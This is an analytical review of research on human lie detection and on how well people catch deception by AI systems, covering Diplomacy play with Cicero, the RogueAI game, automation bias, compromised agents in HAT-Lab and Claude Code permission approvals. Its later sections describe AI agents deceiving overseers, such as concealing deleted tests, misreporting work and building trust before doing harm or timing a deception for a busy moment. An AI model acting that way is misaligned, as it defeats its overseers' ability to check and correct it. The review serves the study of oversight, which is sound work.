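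The point about distrust is fair, and accuracy below chance is possible. In Levine (2023), *Deception detection and question effects*, 81 South Korean students watched interviews with Americans, and their accuracy fell to around 30% for some kinds of question. But the interviewer's questions varied in that study, so the students had different answers to judge. In the squinting studies, participants in different conditions saw the same videos, so odd speakers alone can't explain why squinting changed the ratings.

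Even so, the wider evidence favours Levine. Hand movements are a weak clue, and only about 15 people mentioned them, which is little support for an effect of two standard deviations. Levine also cites a set of meta-analyses by Hartwig and Bond, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), as showing that people tend to rely more on the more informative clues. The two squinting studies also don't agree very well. In the first, wide-eyed students were good at telling liars from honest suspects, and squinting made liars seem *more* honest. Neither happened in the second, which split 54 students among six combinations, leaving only about nine in each. Until someone repeats the experiment with many more speakers, the safer conclusion is that distrust makes people accuse honest speakers more often, not that it reverses their judgement.

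### How the share of lies changes the result

Outside the laboratory, lies and truths rarely come in equal numbers. Park and Levine worked out how this affects accuracy. Take *N* messages, and let *h* be the share that are honest. If a judge recognises truths with accuracy *T* and lies with accuracy *L*, she gets *h* × *N* × *T* of the honest messages right and (1 − *h*) × *N* × *L* of the deceptive ones. Adding these and dividing by *N* gives:

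accuracy = *h* × *T* + (1 − *h*) × *L*

At Bond and DePaulo's rates, people correctly judge 61% of honest messages and 47% of lies. When half the messages are lies, their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.47, or 54%. When only 1% are lies, it is 0.99 × 0.61 + 0.01 × 0.47, or about 61%. Accuracy rises because more of the messages are honest, not because people are more skilled at judging them. Levine describes the relationship as a straight line, with accuracy rising steadily as honest messages become more common, as long as people are truth-biased.

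Her accusations, however, are less often correct when lies are rare. If she judges 10,000 messages, 100 of which are lies, she catches 47 of the lies but also accuses 39% of the 9,900 honest messages, which is 3,861. Only 47 of her 3,908 accusations are correct, or 1.2%. With 5,000 lies among the 10,000, she would make 2,350 correct accusations and 1,950 false ones, so about 55% would be correct. Bond and DePaulo measured almost the same figure, 55.84%, in groups that judged equal numbers of lies and truths.

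The table adds the case of 7% lies, the share of everyday communication that Serota and colleagues estimated from people's own reports.

| Share of messages that are lies | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of someone who believes everything | Share of accusations that are correct | False accusations for each lie caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% | 0.8 |
| 7% | 60% | 93% | 8% | 11 |
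| 1% | 61% | 99% | 1.2% | 82 |

Someone who believes everything is usually right when lies are rare, but catches none of them. Still, if 1% of statements are lies, accusing people on this evidence would be worthwhile only if one missed lie did more harm than about 82 false accusations.

The calculation assumes that the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same when lies become rarer. That may be roughly right if she doesn't know how many lies there are. But a judge who learned that only one message in a hundred was false would surely stop accusing 39% of honest speakers. With a *d′* of 0.20, she would then also catch fewer lies. If she cut her false-alarm rate to 1%, her hit rate would fall to about 1.7%, and fewer than 2% of her accusations would be correct.

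A game player is much better off, because lies are more common and she has some idea how common. In seven-player Mafia, where two players are mafia, a judge with the laboratory rates would be right in about a third of her accusations, compared with two in seven if she accused players at random. That is only slightly better than chance, but far better than 1.2%.

### When there is something to check

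The evidence so far concerns people who have only a statement, and perhaps a face, to judge by, with nothing to compare them with. Levine argues that this is why suspicion helps them so little. When a listener can't test anything in a statement, thinking harder leaves her accuracy close to chance. Careful thought is more useful when she has relevant knowledge or can look up the facts, and the 54% figure then no longer indicates how well she can do.

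Knowing one good fact can be nearly enough to catch lies, as knowing the speakers' incentives was in Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), *Overlooking the Obvious*. Good questions can also bring out useful information. Some questions in the South Korean study raised accuracy to 65%, though others pushed it down to around 30%.

Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers who see someone questioned believe that person more than they would if they heard the same answers without the questions, but don't become more accurate. Presumably, someone who has stood up to questioning seems honest. A manager who asks an employee "Are you sure you phoned?" and hears "Yes" may feel that she has checked, even though the employee has only repeated the claim.

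If the manager opens the phone log, her *d′* can rise sharply. Suppose a check catches 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 1% of true ones, which makes *d′* about 3.6. Among 10,000 statements with 100 lies, she would catch 90 lies and wrongly flag 99 true statements. Nearly half of her accusations would be correct, compared with 1.2% for the judge who had only her impressions.

Her impressions would still be a poor guide to which statements to check. If she checked the 3,908 that seemed dishonest to the judge in the earlier example, her checks would cover 47 of the 100 lies. Choosing 3,908 at random would cover about 39, so nearly all the benefit would come from the checking itself.

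Suspicion therefore raises accuracy when it leads people to evidence that separates true statements from false ones. Whether it does so is less certain. Stel and colleagues cite research in which suspicious people were more eager to look for information. But in Takiguchi (2025), *Examination of the role of dispositional and state suspicion in deceptive ratings*, 260 participants could watch up to five videos of a speaker before deciding whether the speaker was lying, and the more suspicious participants gathered less information. More video of a stranger talking might not have helped them, but a manager who decides that quickly may never check the phone log.

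## How well do players who expect lies detect them?

If expecting lies makes anyone good at catching them, it should be Diplomacy players. They negotiate with the same few people for hours or weeks, can compare what different neighbours tell them, and lose territory when they believe a false promise. People in lie-detection experiments, by contrast, usually hear a stranger for less than a minute and lose nothing if they are fooled.

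In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 messages from twelve games of Diplomacy between people. Senders marked the messages that were lies, and receivers marked the ones they suspected were lies. Each group marked under 5% of messages.

Those low shares are consistent with the game's reputation for betrayal, because a betrayal needs only a few false messages and works better if most of the earlier ones were true. The lies were also hard to check. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorts the lies in this dataset by type, and fewer than 1.7% of all messages are lies about moves, which a receiver can compare with the next set of orders.

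The receivers may have suspected the wrong messages even though the totals were similar. Peskov and colleagues trained a program to predict lies from the conversation and the balance of power between the two players, and it did nearly as well as the players.

### Two dozen games against Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same method of marking messages in games that people played with Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, for a total of 69 if returning players are counted once per game, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99 places. The players knew a computer was taking part, but not which powers it controlled.

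The players suspected Cicero about twice as often as they suspected each other. They marked 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero as lies (14.4%), but only 162 of the 2,276 from other people (7.1%). In a survey, they said that people communicated more transparently than Cicero did.

Cicero seems to have broken commitments less often than people did. The researchers' automatic check found 53 broken commitments in Cicero's 6,960 messages to people (0.76%) and 35 in people's 2,276 messages to each other (1.5%). These counts are rough, since only about half of the cases the check flagged were correct. The check also missed vaguer deceptions, such as agreeing to an alliance and then ignoring it. But even if all 53 were real and the check missed 29% of all broken commitments, Cicero broke only about 75, and the players suspected it of 1,005 lies. Most of those suspicions must have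 been either mistaken or about some other kind of deception. We don't know how many were mistaken, because Cicero didn't mark its own messages as true or false.

The players also lied more to Cicero, sending it 273 lies and each other 45. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all 7,395 messages that people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of opponent, they are about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero a little under three times as often as to each other, not six times. The researchers think people felt free to lie to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

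Cicero was also worse than human players at changing people's minds. Before each round of negotiation, players entered the moves they were planning. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the receiver had not planned the move but made it after the conversation. People and Cicero each tried to persuade in around 8% of their messages, but people adopted 21.1% of other people's suggestions and only 10.9% of Cicero's. Players may have discounted advice from an opponent they took for a machine, or Cicero's advice may have been less convincing. The study can't separate these explanations because every player knew that a computer was in the game, and there was no comparison group who thought they were playing only against people.

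Players got better at identifying Cicero as the game went on. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this with an F-score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of computers a player identified with the share of the player's "computer" guesses that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and even people playing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. But roughly two-thirds of each player's opponents were Cicero, so if the score treats Cicero as the target, someone who called every opponent a computer would also have scored about 0.8. The rise is therefore better evidence that players learned than the final score is that they were skilled. In Meta's 2022 study, the researchers asked players only afterwards whether any opponent was a computer. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as a person once people know that such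 programs exist.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games despite this wariness, mainly by choosing good moves. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, the best form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero's human opponents doubted it and ignored most of its suggestions, so its win rate alone is not evidence that it won by persuading them.

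### Catching five lies out of 45

The messages between people allow a proper test of detection, because both the sender and the receiver marked them. The counts in the paper do describe the same messages. The 162 suspicions, five of them correct, all concern the 2,276 messages that people received from other people, and the 45 lies are those that people said they had told other people. (The paper's totals for messages to Cicero and to people add up to 32 more than its overall total, which is too few to matter.) The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

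| | Receiver suspected a lie | Receiver believed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender marked it as a lie | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Sender did not mark it as a lie | 157 | 2,074 | 2,231 |
| Total | 162 | 2,114 | 2,276 |

The hit rate is 5 out of 45, or 11.1%, and the false-alarm rate is 157 out of 2,231, or 7.0%. Discrimination is therefore:

*d′* = *z*(0.111) − *z*(0.070) = −1.22 − (−1.47) ≈ 0.25

This is close to the 0.20 to 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo's figures give for people judging strangers in a laboratory. On this evidence, hours of high-stakes negotiation made the players no better at telling lies from truths.

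Five hits is a small number, though. If the players had picked 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three lies on average, and five or more about one time in five. With two fewer hits, *d′* would have been about zero, and with two more it would have been 0.47. A 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is about 4% to 24%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the messages came from the same pairs of players. We can therefore rule out that the players catch most lies, but we can't conclude that they do better than chance.

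These players believed 40 of the 45 lies, even though they suspected more than three times as many messages as there were lies. They accepted 93% of messages when 98% were honest, which is the opposite of truth bias. Only 3.1% of their accusations were correct, compared with 2.0% for random accusations.

However, the players' response bias, *c*, is about 1.35, much higher than the 0.18 in Bond and DePaulo's data. Only one message in fifty was a lie, whereas laboratory judges hear lies half the time. The players were much less willing to accuse than those judges, but still more willing than the rarity of lies would justify. They were right 91% of the time, but would have been right 98% of the time if they had believed every message.

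The marks are imperfect. Senders could mark a message as neutral, and some may not have admitted to a lie, so some of the 157 false alarms may have been hits. Players had just ten minutes a turn to negotiate and mark everything they sent and received, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suspect that the number of messages in the early turns overwhelmed inexperienced players. A player in a hurry may well click "truth" without much thought.

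The five hits were also against other people, not Cicero. Cicero dates from 2022, so how people treated its messages is weak evidence of how they would treat a current model's.

### People against newer models

The most direct test with a newer model is *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), which was run at a science festival in Italy. Visitors questioned two GPT-4.1 agents about a fictional crime, such as the theft of banking passwords from a university. Players knew that exactly one agent had permission to lie, and they had to identify it and shut it down. They could ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent saw what the other had said.

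Players chose the right agent in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%, when guessing would have given 50%. That is probably not luck, but it isn't much use either. Trusting too much can't explain the low score, because every player had to accuse one of the agents. In a forced choice like this, accuracy depends on discrimination alone, provided that players don't favour one position on the screen:

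accuracy = Φ(*d′* / √2)

Here Φ is the inverse of *z* and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. An accuracy of 56.6% gives a *d′* of about 0.24, again close to the laboratory figure. The tasks differ too much for the closeness of the two figures to be meaningful, but people who had only two suspects and could question both still did little better than guessing.

Questioning the agents longer didn't help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Asking about specific facts of the case, such as access logs, didn't help either. Players who did so were right in 52.8% of games, compared with 59.5% for those who did not. Both agents knew the same facts, and the player couldn't check their answers against anything outside the conversation.

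Accusing an agent directly may have backfired. In the 37.1% of games where players made an accusation like "you're lying", they chose correctly 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% in the other games. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds, and that the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. This fits Levine's probing effect, in which questioning makes a speaker seem more believable. But players who were already confused may have been more likely to make accusations, and with samples of this size the difference is just small enough that it could be due to chance.

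The deceptive agent's answers contained clues that players seem to have overlooked. It answered with a question three times as often as the truthful agent (0.36 times per answer, compared with 0.12). It also hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful agent, and its answers were slightly shorter. A simple statistical model that used these three features and the number of ellipses correctly identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time. Even the rule of accusing whichever agent used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time.

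The result shows that the conversations contained more evidence than people used, but the comparison is a little unfair to the players. The statistical model learned from hundreds of games labeled with the answers, while most visitors had presumably never played before. Someone who had seen the results of fifty games might notice an agent that keeps answering with questions. The clues might also disappear if the agent used a different model or had different instructions.

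### What the other games measured

Candussio and colleagues note that most work on language models in deception games sets models against other models. Studies that include people rarely report whether the people caught any lies.

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) reports 21 games of Mafia played among 64 people, with one AI player in each game, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. People knew that one player was an AI but not which one. When they guessed after each game, 59.6% of their guesses were correct. A player choosing at random among about seven others would be right only 15% of the time, though Eckhaus and colleagues take the result as a sign that people struggle to spot the AI. The AI won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as a bystander. The paper does not separately report how often people voted for a mafia member, so it is unclear whether the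 AI lied well when it was mafia or won because its partner did.

Recognizing that a player is an AI takes a different skill from recognizing that it is lying. An AI bystander in Mafia may never say anything false about its role, and a player who correctly identifies it as the AI has learned nothing about which side it is on. The same problem limits *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which middle-school students played a game called DoppelBot. Three to five students chatted anonymously with an equal number of bots, each pretending to be one of the students, and voted out the players they thought were bots. The bots used GPT-4o-mini and copied the students' slang and hobbies.

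Students voted more accurately with practice, even though Schumacher and colleagues gave the bots more personal information on the second day. The students first relied on how messages sounded, and later relied more on things they knew about each other that the bots did not. The study measured whether people can recognise an impostor, but the change resembles how people discover everyday lies, which is mostly through outside information.

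Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind*, come closer to measuring suspicion on its own. They had eight volunteers each play ten short games of Werewolf with four AI players, and counted the volunteers' votes separately from the results. The AI player they had designed to avoid suspicion received an average of 0.19 human votes per game, while the most suspected of the other AI players received 0.32. Random voting would give each AI player 0.25. With about 64 appearances for each type of AI player, the gap between the best and the worst is only about eight votes. The averages also mix games in which the AI player was the werewolf with games in which it was an innocent villager, so they show whom the volunteers suspected but not whether they were right.

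*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes games of Avalon, another hidden-role game, in which three people played with three AI agents. The people expected lies, but the researchers did not tell them that any AI was playing. Some noticed anyway. All of the AI agents were on the Good side, so the study does not test whether people who don't know about an AI can catch it lying.

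A better measure isn't hard to design. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) lists a "role hit rate" for its eight-player Werewolf games, separately from the win rates. If researchers also recorded what each person believed about every other player after each speech, they could see which statements misled people and whether telling them about the AI made any difference.

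### Suspecting a player and suspecting a message

The Diplomacy players believed most of the messages they received, even though they knew that lying was allowed and that a computer was in the game. They had to say whether they believed each message as it arrived. They believed 93% of the messages from other people and about six in seven of those from Cicero, the opponent they distrusted most.

A player can be right to think both "she will probably lie to me before this game is over" and "this message is probably true". Suppose that a neighbour lies in 2% of her messages, the rate between people in these games, and that the lies are scattered at random. After 35 messages, she has more likely than not lied at least once, but any given message is still probably true, and expecting a lie doesn't tell the player which message it is. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, players received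 an average of 33 messages from other people, of which fewer than one was a lie.

In Mafia, players instead have to decide who is on the other side, and a mafia member can say many true things. Eckhaus and colleagues found that players tended to vote out whoever had talked the most, which is a judgement about how someone behaved rather than about any particular claim. *Tells of a Lying Machine* gives an example from Werewolf, in which a wolf dismisses two matching inspection reports as too much of a coincidence. An honest villager could make the same argument. Knowing that the speaker is a wolf explains why he said it, but it doesn't settle whether the reports are false.

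In principle, judging a player should be easier than judging a message, because evidence accumulates. If each of *n* statements gave an independent clue with discrimination *d′*, a listener who combined them perfectly would have a total discrimination of *d′* × √*n*. Sixteen statements at 0.25 each would give 1.0, enough to pick the liar from two speakers about 76% of the time. The people at the Italian festival showed no sign of combining clues this way, since those who asked the most questions did no better. Combining clues would be harder still in Diplomacy, because most of a liar's messages are true and contain no clue.

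A player who distrusts someone can also protect herself without detecting any lies. If Germany promises England that his fleet is heading for Sweden, England can think he probably means it and still keep a fleet at home in case he doesn't. She marks the message as true. If it was a lie, it counts as one she missed, but she loses much less than a player who trusted him and left her coast undefended.

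## How readily do overseers take an AI system at its word?

An engineer who merges a change without checking the coding agent's report has taken no precaution against being misled, unlike the Diplomacy player who keeps a fleet at home. Psychologists studied people in the engineer's position long before language models existed, mostly in cockpits and hospitals, where machines could fail but nobody expected them to lie.

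### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system or leave its output unchecked, produces two kinds of mistake. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system failed to point it out, and a commission error when she follows wrong advice. For example, an engineer makes an omission error if she doesn't notice that a coding agent deleted two failing tests without mentioning it, and a commission error if she switches off a security check on the agent's bad advice.

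*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that people using software that warns of prescribing errors overlooked errors it had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. But when the alerts were right, prescribing errors fell dramatically, so ignoring the software would have been a poor remedy. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study in which a machine wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from patients' heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

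A related problem is complacency, in which people stop watching a system closely enough. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain both problems in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their own tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An operator can therefore be complacent without holding any particular belief about the system, because he may be looking at something else.

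People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks, and when their shift is ending, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, had already listed workload and the system's reliability among the things that affect how well people monitor it. The evidence on workload is mixed, however. In the prescribing experiment, neither harder tasks nor interruptions made any difference, though its researchers had expected them to.

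In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied automation's first failure after a run of correct performance. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The first failure matters most for deception because the first lie an AI system tells an overseer will probably come after many honest reports.

Relaxing after a good run can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a report is wrong with probability *p*, accepting a wrong report costs *H*, and a check that always finds the fault costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile when:

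*p* × *H* > *c*

If a check takes the engineer 20 minutes and a bug wastes ten hours of work, she should check her agent's reports if more than one in 30 is wrong. At the 37% rate of unfaithful reports that Yang and colleagues found, she should check every one. But if her agent's last hundred reports were all correct, its error rate is probably below about 3%, and she could reasonably stop checking.

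This reasoning has two weak points. Unless she checked the hundred reports, she doesn't know that they were correct, only that nothing has visibly gone wrong so far. The calculation also assumes that the next report will be like the earlier ones, which is reasonable for random faults but not for a system that lies only when it has something to gain.

### Trust in competence and trust in honesty

People can trust a system because they think it can do the job, or because they think it will tell them the truth. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, draw on Parasuraman and Riley in saying that appropriate reliance depends on accurately judging both a system's capabilities and its intent. Automation bias is mostly about capabilities. A driver who follows a satnav down a closed road has overestimated its accuracy, and honesty isn't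 at issue. The truth-default concerns honesty, as when the manager believed her employee's "yes".

People can trust someone's competence without trusting their intentions. Cicero's opponents in Diplomacy were losing to a player that was evidently good at the game, but they still marked its messages as lies twice as often as messages from other people. The reverse is also common, as when someone is sure that a friend means well but doesn't trust him to repair the boiler.

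Trusting an AI system's ability and assuming it is honest usually lead an overseer to the same decision. One engineer merges a change because she thinks the agent is a better programmer than she is. Another merges it because she has never imagined that the report could be false. The two engineers need different evidence to change their minds. A log of the agent's past mistakes might persuade the first to check more, but it might not affect the second, who could read them all as honest errors.

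A record of accurate work is also much better evidence of competence than of honesty. Musaffar and colleagues mention a hypothesis from earlier research that a compromised model might act helpfully to gain trust and do harm later. An overseer who judged such a model by its record would trust it most just before it began doing harm.

Most experiments on automation bias use systems that make mistakes without trying to mislead anyone. They show how often people accept false output, but give only indirect evidence about how people would respond to a system with a motive to lie.

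### Teachers who left a machine's harsh mark in place

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people correct a mistake less when they think a machine made it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half read that an algorithm had. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was three points too low, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was three points too high. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

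Finding the right mark took no expertise, because a list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. Still, teachers who saw the harsh mark from a colleague ended up 1.39 points away from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who saw it from an algorithm. The unadjusted difference is 0.2 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.3 points, or 22%, their headline figure.

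The AI label had an effect, but it was modest compared with the teachers' general reluctance to change an existing mark. Almost half of the three-point error remained even when the mark carried a human colleague's name. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Teachers ended up 1.93 points from the fair mark with a human label and 1.81 points with an algorithm label.

Rigissa Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026): "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' answers to later questions partly support her. Goulas and colleagues asked them to rate the grader on five qualities, including ability and intent, and tested which ratings could account for the effect of the label. For the harsh mark, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect. Perceived intent accounted for much less and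 was not statistically significant. This suggests the teachers deferred to the algorithm because of its perceived competence rather than its perceived good intentions.

This result should be treated with caution. The teachers rated the grader after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the human's for both harsh and lenient marks. It is hard to see why teachers would defer more to the algorithm because of its ability if they considered it less able. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness signals competence and so narrows the gap, but teachers still rated the human as more able.

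Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology showed the clearest deference to the harsh algorithm. But the differences between groups are uncertain, and the ranges of plausible values overlap for some groups.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

The teachers had the right answer in front of them, but overseers more often have to find it. To study this situation, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question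 online and gave a last estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After about 16 hours of research each, the participants were right on 73% or 74%, depending on their group. They would have done as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. One group also received research suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answers, which did not help. Experts later judged that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

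Checking GPT-4's answers also made participants more confident in them. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had learned something, but it still rose, which left them further from the truth than before they checked. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as a sign that it was right.

How much should it count when a search finds nothing? That depends on how often the same search would have exposed a wrong answer. Someone who starts out 75% sure has odds of 3 to 1, and the rule for updating them is:

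new odds = old odds × (chance of finding nothing if the answer is right ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is wrong)

Suppose 75% of answers are right, and a surgeon who checks them finds nothing wrong with 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. When she finds nothing wrong, she can be 93% sure the answer is right. A layperson who can't follow the medical literature might find nothing wrong with 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so finding nothing wrong should raise her confidence only to 78%. Recchia and colleagues' participants seem to have been as confident after a layperson's search as a surgeon could be after hers.

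Lack of knowledge can't fully explain this, though. People who correctly judged how little their research could show would, on average, have become slightly less confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. They warn that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better methods of checking.

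Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed transcripts from an earlier experiment. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had found that people talking with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone, which seemed encouraging for oversight. But the reanalysis found that on questions of fact, people did best when they didn't discuss the question with the model at all, and worse the longer they talked. Much of the gain might have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. People who do this score well without ever catching the model in an error on a subject they don't know. In a second set of questions, about long stories, conversation length made no difference.

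Checking does not always keep a trusting overseer from being misled. These participants could search the whole internet, but much of what they found was harder to interpret than the manager's phone log.

### Agents that worked against their users

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone tries to mislead people through an AI, which nobody did in the two experiments above. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace in which people complete tasks with an AI agent's help, such as choosing the best job applicant or answering email. Each of the 303 participants did three of the nine tasks. In every task, the researchers had compromised the agent, as an outside attacker might, so that it gave the user a misleading result or did something harmful.

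Participants didn't know this. A tutorial encouraged them to work naturally and concentrate on the task. They did see one of three kinds of security warning, and the weakest was a single general notice at the start, which only 24% of those who received it said they had noticed. This group is the nearest to ordinary, unwarned users, and the study's best-known figures come from it. (Stronger warnings helped somewhat.)

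After the tasks, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They counted the 8.6% who answered "yes" or "unsure" as having perceived the deception, and the 2.7% who also correctly described the cause of the problem as having identified it.

The first measure is generous because a participant who vaguely remembered an odd sentence counted as a success, and the question prompted people to think back over what they had seen. The second is strict because someone who realised the agent's recommendation was wrong, and would have rejected it at work, could still fail if they couldn't explain what had happened to the agent. An overseer needs to notice enough to stop and check, which falls somewhere between the two. Neither measure shows whether people who had doubts acted on them.

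The paper presents 8.6% as a share of participants, but the arithmetic fits a share of tasks. Its results list 183 people in this group, who would have done 549 tasks at three each. If they perceived deception in 47 tasks and identified it in 15, the rates would be 8.6% and 2.7%. The methods description puts only 101 people in the group, but the overall results fit 183. Elsewhere, the paper counts 85 of all 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, which is consistent with an overall rate of 14.1% per task because each person had three chances to perceive one.

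A single deception would have got past the user more than nine times in ten, but she would be more likely to notice at least one if the agent deceived her repeatedly.

Li and colleagues had no honest agents for comparison, so we don't know how many users would have answered "unsure" about a good result. Without that number, we can't calculate the false-alarm rate or how well participants told compromised agents from sound ones. If anything, the 8.6% includes some lucky guesses.

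#### Did experts do worse?

Li and colleagues describe an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced computing skills noticed fewer deceptions than others. Under the weakest warning, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for everyone else. In one coding task, no expert noticed a deception, while 8.1% of other users did.

They report no significance test for this comparison. If the percentages again refer to tasks, the experts perceived 14 of 207 deceptions and the others 33 of 342, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. Combining all three kinds of warning doesn't make the gap more convincing. The evidence on education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6% of deceptions, compared with 10.7% for people with less education, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

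The safer reading is that expertise did not protect people, which is still surprising. Li and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of an agent's work and assume the agent did it honestly. One participant said, "I trust the AI to get the logic right," and checked only for simple mistakes in the code. His knowledge helped him test the agent's competence when the problem was its honesty. The experts were all in computing, however, so doctors or recruiters might behave differently.

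#### Attention and trust

Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked an AI's output, but they perceived no more deceptions than the other participants. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but perceived the deception in it only 7.3% of the time.

Trust during the task seemed to matter more. When participants had little trust in the agent's answer, they perceived the deception 23% of the time, compared with 7% when they trusted it more. Distrust may have made them more observant, but noticing something odd would also have lowered their trust. Trust measured before the tasks avoids this problem, but the evidence on it is mixed. Across the whole study, people who perceived an attack had started with slightly less trust than the others. But in a separate analysis, people who started with low and high trust had almost identical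 detection rates, 8.2% and 8.3% respectively.

Li and colleagues think the main difference from older kinds of fraud is that the user has delegated the work. People who receive an unexpected email have some reason to ask whether it is safe, but someone who has given an agent a job is more likely to ask whether it is done. In Levine's terms, the email may contain a trigger, while the agent's report arrives when and where the user expects it.

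The study is limited as evidence about deceptive AI because an outsider had turned the agents against their users, so the agents had no aims of their own to conceal. Their misbehaviour was also fixed in advance. A model that was trying to deceive could wait for a busy moment and adapt its answers to the user's questions, which might make it harder to catch. It might also have to keep a false story consistent over weeks, which a 40-minute experiment doesn't test.

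### Clicking "approve" on a dangerous command

In the second study of unwarned users, the danger was visible to them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well this works. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

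Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests in ordinary work, where nearly all requests are presumably harmless, so testers late in a session were treating a dangerous command almost like any other.

The decline fits the older findings about reliable systems, since each harmless request gives people less reason to read the next one. But it may exaggerate the effect of repetition, because testers who clicked through quickly would have reached fifty requests sooner and might have missed the command at any point.

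Very few of these failures can have come from misjudging the agent's honesty, because the agent didn't lie and the request showed the command that the tester was approving. Some testers may not have understood the command, but they were professionals, and most of the approvals probably happened because they didn't read it properly. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether overseers read what they approve, but almost no evidence about whether they could see through a misleading description of a harmful command. They would presumably do no better at that harder task.

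The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than in real work. But they were working in a test environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them, and an engineer whose own files were at risk might read more closely.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment to support a product change that replaces most permission requests with an automatic check by default. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and poor human performance made the change look better. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but Anthropic chose the commands, and an independent test with other commands could give quite different figures.

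Data from ordinary use point the same way. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but this alone is weak evidence that they are too trusting, because if 97% of commands were safe and useful, a perfect overseer would approve 97% of them. The stronger evidence is that many users have arranged not to see the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some time switched off the permission system or told it to stop asking about commands of a certain kind, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with it switched off. These users have decided, rightly or wrongly, that watching for danger isn't worth the interruptions, which is different from failing to notice a particular danger.

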